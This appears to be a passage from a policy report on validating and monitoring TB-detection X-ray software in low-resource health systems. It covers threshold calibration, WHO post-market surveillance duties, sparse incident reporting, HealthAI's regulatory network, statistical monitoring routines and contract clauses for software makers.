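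The delay caused by local validation is a limited problem, because everyone in a cross-sectional study gets a laboratory test and so is better off than under routine screening. Only people outside the study sites have to wait, and programmes there can start by using the software just to find additional cases.

Validating the software in every clinic isn't feasible, because a clinic that diagnoses 20 people with TB a year would need seven years to find 139 cases, and the maker would have replaced the software several times by then. One study per country is not always the right approach either. Zambia may need one study for HIV clinics and another for mining towns, while a clinic in southern Zambia and one across the border in Zimbabwe could probably share a study.

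There are also options between a full study and none. The Stop TB Partnership describes four approaches:

| Approach | What the programme does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full study | Follows WHO's toolkit | Takes time, money and research staff |
| Iterative calibration | Starts with a published threshold, tests a sample of people, adjusts, then repeats with all the results combined | Screens the first patients at a threshold that may be wrong |
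| Reactive adjustment | Lowers the threshold if it finds many patients with low scores, and raises it if few tests are positive | Finds missed patients only if staff also test some people with low scores |
| "Set and forget" | Keeps a published or recommended threshold throughout | Assumes that local patients resemble those in the original study |

The Partnership does not generally recommend "set and forget". A small regulator could reasonably require every programme to run the software on a few hundred local X-rays before use and report what share it flagged, which takes a few days and no laboratory tests. It could require only programmes whose patients differ from those in any published study to measure accuracy. Checking the share flagged would have exposed the problem with the maker's threshold in Manila. It would not catch software that flags a sensible number of people but picks the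 wrong ones, so the published evidence for the product still has to be good.

### Sharing the work

A regional image library is attractive because many studies can use the same stored X-rays. A country that tested six products on separate groups of 1,390 people would need 8,340 laboratory tests, costing about US$108,000, but with a library it would need 1,390 tests for all six, costing about US$18,000. When a maker releases a new version, the library's staff can run it on the same images without testing anyone else. WHO encourages countries that plan to adopt the software later to start collecting X-rays and laboratory results now.

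Nobody appears to have published what a regional library would cost to run. Testing would probably cost less than maintaining the library, which involves removing names from the images, keeping the images secret from the makers, negotiating the transfer of patient data across borders and adding images as clinics buy new machines. FIND already runs a platform of this kind, so a group of countries might do better to add images from their own patients to it, provided they can see results for those patients separately.

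Countries can also share the cost by pooling their studies. To contribute 28 patients with TB at 10% prevalence, each of five countries would test 280 people and spend US$3,640. Together they would have about 140 patients and a margin of error of five percentage points. But each country's own result would have a margin of about 11 points, so the pooled figure is useful only if the five populations are similar. Worodria and colleagues avoided this problem by enrolling enough people to compare the seven countries in their study as well as the products, but a study of that size needs a research network and outside funding.

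Universities can do the technical part. Nzimande and colleagues reused X-rays from a clinic study in Lesotho and South Africa and from Lesotho's national TB survey, and Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands ran CAD4TB on them offline. The clinic study was especially valuable because its staff asked every participant for two sputum samples, whatever the X-ray showed. An agency that wants to build local skills could send a staff member to work on the analysis.

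Regional bodies can help with training. PAHO, for example, has held a webinar on choosing thresholds, in which countries described their own experience. Regional bodies could also keep a public register of local validations, listing the software version, patients, threshold and result for each. This would be useful because programmes that found the software disappointing have little reason to publish, and a neighbouring country may be about to buy the same product.

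## Monitoring AI tools after approval

A local validation study covers one version of a tool and one group of patients. If the clinic later buys a different X-ray machine or starts screening former miners, the results may no longer apply. Post-market surveillance means collecting and acting on evidence about a product after it goes on sale. For most devices it depends on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong, which is easier with a broken infusion pump than with a program that wrongly clears a patient.

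### Reports, recalls and inspections

WHO's *Guidance for post-market surveillance and market surveillance of medical devices* (2020) covers all devices, including AI software, and divides the work among users, manufacturers and regulators.

Users have no formal duty to report problems, though most information about how a device performs in practice comes from them. A nurse who notices a problem should write down the product details and tell the manufacturer. For software, WHO asks for the version number and, ideally, screenshots.

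The maker has to record every complaint and decide whether to investigate. It must also report serious incidents to the national regulator, by these deadlines unless national law sets others:

| What happened | Maker's deadline |
|---|---|
| A serious threat to public health | 48 hours |
| A death or serious decline in someone's health | 10 days |
| An incident that might have caused either | 30 days |

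WHO counts indirect harm such as a missed or delayed diagnosis, so a wrongly cleared TB patient is reportable in principle.

If the risk is unacceptable, the maker has to correct it, for example by recalling the product, updating the software remotely, or advising clinics to retest patients. The maker explains the correction to users in a field safety notice.

The regulator forwards complaints to the maker, reviews the maker's investigation and can order further action. It can also have products tested, or send inspectors to read the maker's records. WHO advises new agencies to start by reviewing reports and add testing later.

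Prequalification can add to a manufacturer's duties. WHO requires makers of male circumcision devices to follow its surveillance guidance to stay on its prequalification list (*Post-market Surveillance*). It would presumably require the same of makers of TB detection software.

### How few reports arrive

Nobody appears to publish counts of device incidents in low-income countries. The nearest figures are for medicines, which most agencies have monitored for longer. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacovigilance Systems in Developing Countries* found that Singapore received 3,853 side-effect reports per million people a year, while Laos received 0.4, or about three a year for the whole country. In the seven countries for which the review found data, the share of health facilities that send at least ten reports a year was 2.2% in Zimbabwe, 0.26% in Tanzania, 0.14% in Kenya and zero in the other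 four.

Reports of medication errors are rarer still. *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa* counted 4,205 reports over 21 years, or about 200 a year, from 15 of the continent's 36 national centres.

Device reporting is newer. India had no systematic way of collecting device incidents before 2015, according to *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). The country now has a network of monitoring centres. *Materiovigilance in Perspective* notes that Indian makers and importers must report serious events, while reporting is voluntary for health workers.

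Lack of money is not the only obstacle to monitoring. In Saudi Arabia, a rich country, the regulator received 114 device reports in 2017, according to *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*. The FDA received more than 150,000 in 2007. Over 66% of the Saudi intensive-care nurses surveyed had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system.

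### Why a missed patient leaves no report

Better reporting would still miss the most serious error TB detection software makes, which is giving a low score to someone who has TB. When a clinic sends a woman with early TB home because of a low score, it takes no sputum sample, so no test result shows the error. If she is diagnosed months later, staff will probably assume she fell ill after the visit and see no reason to file a report.

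Even good software misses some patients, so a single missed patient is not evidence of a fault. The programme needs to know whether the software starts to miss a larger share of people with TB. Incident reports cannot show this, because they do not include how many people the clinic screened or how many of them had TB. WHO expects makers to look for trends in incidents, for example every month, but they cannot find a trend if nobody files reports.

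Staff notice false alarms more easily than missed patients, so they are more likely to complain about wasted tests. A programme that raised its threshold in response would miss even more patients.

### What US incident reports contain

The United States has one of the largest collections of device incident reports, but it contains little about AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a sample of 823 AI devices, an average of just over one report per device, although many of the devices had been on sale for only a few years.

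A laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app together accounted for 594 of the reports. Programs that sort scans by urgency, which are much closer to TB detection software, had two reports in total.

Reports about AI devices were also less complete than those about devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
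|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without the location, nobody can tell whether errors cluster in hospitals with a particular scanner or group of patients.

The form suits AI badly. Reporters have to choose between malfunction, injury and death, and they chose malfunction for 91% of the AI reports. Babic and colleagues point out that losing accuracy because the patients have changed does not fit the usual idea of a malfunction. Both people whose deaths were reported had used the glucose meter, and the reporters did not attribute either death to the device.

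One report concerns a possible missed diagnosis. A patient had a negative result from a program that analyses blood flow in the heart, and later developed serious chest pain. The result came into question only because the patient got worse.

Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no US incident report or European notice for 826 of 903 AI devices. Makers had nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. The search may have missed reports filed under other names. Even so, a regulator should not treat an empty incident record as evidence that a tool is accurate.

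*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) presents a dashboard for assessing and predicting how FDA-cleared AI software performs in clinical use. The Global Harmonization Working Party, which brings together device regulators and industry, has proposed a *Playbook for Design and Implementation of Active Post-Market Surveillance System*. Active surveillance means collecting data instead of waiting for complaints. This is the right approach for AI, but a dashboard probably needs electronic records, which many clinics that use TB detection software do not have.

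### What a regulator can learn from abroad

A software fault affects every clinic that runs the same version, so a country can benefit when a hospital abroad notices it. Other problems are specific to the place where the tool is used.

| Problem | Can a relying authority learn of it from abroad? | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault, such as attaching a score to the wrong patient | Yes | Safety notices and recalls |
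| Security flaw | Yes | The maker's notices |
| Poor quality management at the maker | Yes | Foreign audits and WHO notices |
| Threshold that doesn't suit local patients | No | Local laboratory tests |
| New X-ray machine that shifts the scores | Rarely | The clinic's own records |
| More patients with HIV or scarred lungs | No | The clinic's own records |

WHO expects makers to report a corrective action to the regulators of all affected countries only if national law requires it, so a country without a device law may not receive these warnings. Its agency can still check the FDA's recall database and the European notices that Ren and colleagues searched, since both are public. One person could look once a month for notices about the six TB products that met WHO's standards. The agency also needs a list of which clinics run which version so that it knows whom to warn.

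Even a well-connected regulator gets much of its information from within its own country. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* shows that incident reports made up 62% to 76% of what the health ministry received each year from 2019, with manufacturers' safety notices and other enquiries making up the rest.

The maker of a cloud product can sometimes see a local problem before the clinic does. All the scores pass through its server, so it could notice that one clinic's scores had dropped after the clinic changed its X-ray machine. It could not tell whether the software was now missing patients, because it does not have the laboratory results.

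### HealthAI's Global Regulatory Network

HealthAI, an independent non-profit based in Geneva, is building a system for countries to share warnings about AI tools. According to HealthAI, its Global Regulatory Network had ten members after Portugal joined in July 2026. The others are Brazil, India, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Vietnam and Zambia. HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* records that Rwanda finalised an agreement in late 2025, but Rwanda was not among the ten members.

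The network offers three main things, at different stages of completion:

| Service | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training and advice | Running. HealthAI assesses each member's regulatory system and holds workshops, including one in Lusaka in November 2025 with 15 participants. |
| Public directory of approved AI products | Open to everyone since 18 November 2026. |
| Early warning system for harm from AI tools | Under development. HealthAI plans to start testing it in the first quarter of 2027. |

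A regulator that joined HealthAI's network today should not expect any alerts from its warning system yet. HealthAI tells prospective members that countries in the network participate in the system, but *Collaboration in Practice*, a March presentation by a member of HealthAI's staff, listed it as something to establish (Magkilat, 2026). The programme for HealthAI's November forum included the launch of the directory but not of the warning system.

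HealthAI's *Global Public Directory* combines approval data from several countries, and members maintain their own entries. A regulator in Malawi could already use it to look up which authorities have approved an X-ray tool and then ask them for their assessments. The directory covers only approvals, so regulators cannot use it to find out how well a tool performs in use.

The planned warning system should help most with software faults, which are the same everywhere, but it can only pass on what members report. If no clinic in Zambia or Peru finds out that its software is missing patients, the system can't warn other members about the problem.

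Warnings also have to reach the right office. The United Kingdom and Portugal joined through their device regulators, but most other members joined through a health ministry or, in India's case, a research institute and the government's AI programme. Zambia's health ministry, for example, would have to forward an alert to the country's medicines regulator, which may be the only body with the power to act on it.

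HealthAI had 18 staff in 2025, which is few for ten countries. Its funders include governments and foundations, but also Johnson & Johnson, which makes medical devices, and Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing. This funding does not make its work unreliable, but members should ask how it would handle a warning about a funder's product.

### A minimum routine

A country can measure the local problems itself. No guideline appears to set out a routine for AI tools in a poor health system, but much of what one needs already exists in TB programmes or in WHO's guidance. The routine below needs a spreadsheet, some laboratory tests and one trained person at the national programme:

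1. Each clinic keeps a log of the software version, threshold and X-ray machine, with the date of every change.
2. Each month it reports the flag rate, which is the share of people screened whom the software flags.
3. It also reports the share of flagged people whose TB the laboratory confirms.
4. A few clinics test a random sample of the people whom the software did not flag.
5. When staff diagnose anyone with TB, they check whether the software cleared that person in the past year.

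The first three steps cost almost nothing. For the fourth, the programme can follow WHO's suggestion for laboratory tests and monitor quality at a network of sentinel sites when ordinary clinics cannot. The sites should differ in their patients and X-ray machines. The fifth step picks up some patients who would otherwise go unrecorded, but only those who return to a clinic that has access to their earlier score.

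The programme could also run the same 50 or so stored X-rays through the software every month to catch unannounced updates. This would not reveal a problem with a new X-ray machine, because the stored images came from the old one.

The flag rate varies by chance, so the programme needs limits that tell it when to investigate. If the usual rate is p and the clinic screens n people a month, reasonable limits are:

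p ± 3 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

A clinic that normally flags 36% of the 1,000 people it screens each month would investigate if the rate fell below about 31% or rose above about 41%. With only 100 people a month, the limits would be about 22% and 50%, so a small clinic should combine several months of data.

### When a warning sign looks like good news

Monitoring only the patients who are flagged can be badly misleading. For example, a clinic where 10% of people have TB might install a new X-ray detector that lowers the software's scores. At the same threshold, sensitivity could drop from 90% to 70% while specificity rises from 70% to 85%. For simplicity, the table assumes that everyone flagged gives a sample and that the laboratory finds every case.

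| Per 1,000 people screened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 205 |
| Confirmed by the laboratory | 90 | 70 |
| Share of flagged people confirmed | 25% | 34% |
| People with TB whom the software cleared | 10 | 30 |
| Share of cleared people who have TB | 1.6% | 3.8% |

The software now misses three times as many patients, but a manager who saw only the laboratory's lighter workload and higher share of positive tests would probably be pleased. The fall in the flag rate is a reason to investigate, though it could also mean that healthier people were coming to the clinic.

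The clinic can tell these explanations apart by testing cleared people at random. If it tested 100 of them a month for three months, it would expect to find about five with TB before the change and about 11 after it. If the TB rate among cleared people had not changed, the clinic would find 11 or more cases only about 1% of the time. At US$13 each, the 300 tests would cost US$3,900.

Reading the two monthly figures together helps to narrow down the cause:

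| Flag rate | Share confirmed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | More false alarms, perhaps from a software update, a new machine or more patients with scarred lungs |
| Down | Up | Scores have fallen, and the software may be missing patients |
| Up | Up | More TB among the people screened |
| Steady | Down | Poor sputum samples, a laboratory fault or less TB |

These are starting points for an investigation, since two changes at once can cancel each other out.

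### What 3,000 negative tests show

Suppose a programme tests 3,000 randomly chosen people whom the software cleared, and none has TB. If one in 1,000 cleared people really had TB, the chance of this result would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A higher rate would make finding no cases even less likely, so the programme can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the people the software clears have TB. When n tests find no cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. If the programme had found three cases in the 3,000 tests, its best estimate would be 0.1%, and the upper limit would rise to about 0.26%.

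This is the share of cleared people who have TB, not the share of TB patients whom the software misses. If a campaign screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have TB, and clears about 7,000, a rate of 0.1% means that the software misses seven of 100 patients. If only 0.2% had TB, seven missed patients would be about a third of the 20 patients. The same clean result would then give little reassurance about the software, although the campaign would still be missing few people.

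The limit also depends on the laboratory test. If the test detects only 80% of the TB in this group, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%. People who feel well often have trouble coughing up sputum. If those who can't produce a sample are more or less likely to have TB than the rest, the result will be wrong.

Testing 3,000 people would cost US$39,000 and take 60 working days at a laboratory that runs 50 tests a day, which only makes sense for a large programme. A programme that screens 100,000 people a year would clear about 70,000. Testing one in 20 of those would give more than 3,000 results, even after some people failed to give a sample. Staff should not choose whom to test, because they would tend to pick people who look ill. Instead, they could test every cleared person whose registration number ends in 07, 27, 47, 67 or 87.

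A national total can hide a problem at one clinic. If 30 clinics each test 100 people and find nothing, the pooled tests rule out a national rate above 0.1%, but each clinic's tests rule out only a rate above 3%. The programme should therefore check each clinic's flag rate, even if it pools the random tests.

The same rule applies to reviews of a language model's advice. If senior clinicians find nothing dangerous in 300 randomly chosen consultations, the true rate of dangerous advice is probably below 1%, provided the clinicians can recognise it.

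### Acting on the results

When the figures change, the easiest check is the log of software versions, thresholds and X-ray machines. A new detector installed in the same week is a strong clue. If random tests then confirm that the software is missing more patients, the programme has several options short of switching it off, such as lowering the threshold, or going back to testing everyone with symptoms and using the software only for the rest. WHO advises regulators to weigh a faulty device against having no device at all, and the answer may not be obvious where nobody else can read the X-rays.

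Patients already sent home also need follow-up. WHO lists retesting patients and reviewing earlier results among the possible corrections for a diagnostic device. This is easier for software than for most tests because the clinic may still have the images. In the new detector example, a three-month delay would mean about 60 more missed patients. The clinic could apply a corrected threshold to the scores of everyone it screened in that time and call back anyone newly flagged, if it has kept the scores and patients' contact details.

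### Who pays

Random testing can add a lot to the cost of the software. At the price agreed in July 2026, a programme with 20 X-ray units would pay US$50,000 to US$57,000 a year for licences, and 3,000 tests would add about 70% to 80% to that. But the price cut saves such a programme at least US$83,000 a year, and half of that saving would pay for the tests.

Companies could pay for the random tests, since WHO makes them responsible for monitoring their own products and lists follow-up performance studies as one way to do it. However, WHO's minimum requirement is only that they collect and respond to feedback. If a company funds the tests, the programme should still choose the patients and keep the results, because the company would benefit from favourable results.

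Donors could also pay for random testing. The Global Fund could treat it as part of the cost of screening, but it has already dropped its requirement for batch checks on malaria tests, so a programme cannot rely on donor money lasting. The safest arrangement is probably a fixed line in the screening programme's own budget, starting with a few hundred tests a year at the clinics whose patients differ most from those in published studies.

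### Reporting duties in purchase contracts

A purchase contract can cover the reporting of problems as well as software updates. WHO suggests that makers or their distributors discuss feedback with health facilities as part of the purchase order, and it offers its guidance to procurement agencies as well as regulators. It does not supply model wording for AI software. A useful contract could require the company to:

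- report serious incidents to the buyer and the national regulator within WHO's deadlines, including incidents abroad that involve the same version;
- pass on every recall, safety notice and security warning from any country;
- supply each clinic's scores every month in a format that the programme can analyse;
- help to re-score earlier patients after a fault, and pay for their laboratory tests.

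The buyer should also refuse any clause that stops it from sharing its results with regulators or other countries, because it may be the first to find a fault in the software.

These duties are useful only if the buyer can enforce them. A small country is unlikely to sue a foreign company over a late report, but it can pay in instalments and withhold one. The Global Drug Facility could put the same terms into its long-term agreements so that countries don't have to negotiate alone. If the software is donated, there is no payment to withhold, so the ministry would have to agree the terms before accepting it.

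A contract binds only the company and the buyer. If a private hospital buys the same software directly, the company has no contractual duty to the ministry for that sale, and only a law can require the company to report what happens there. The regulator can still make the reporting duties a condition of registration, or of the importer's licence if the country does not yet register devices.
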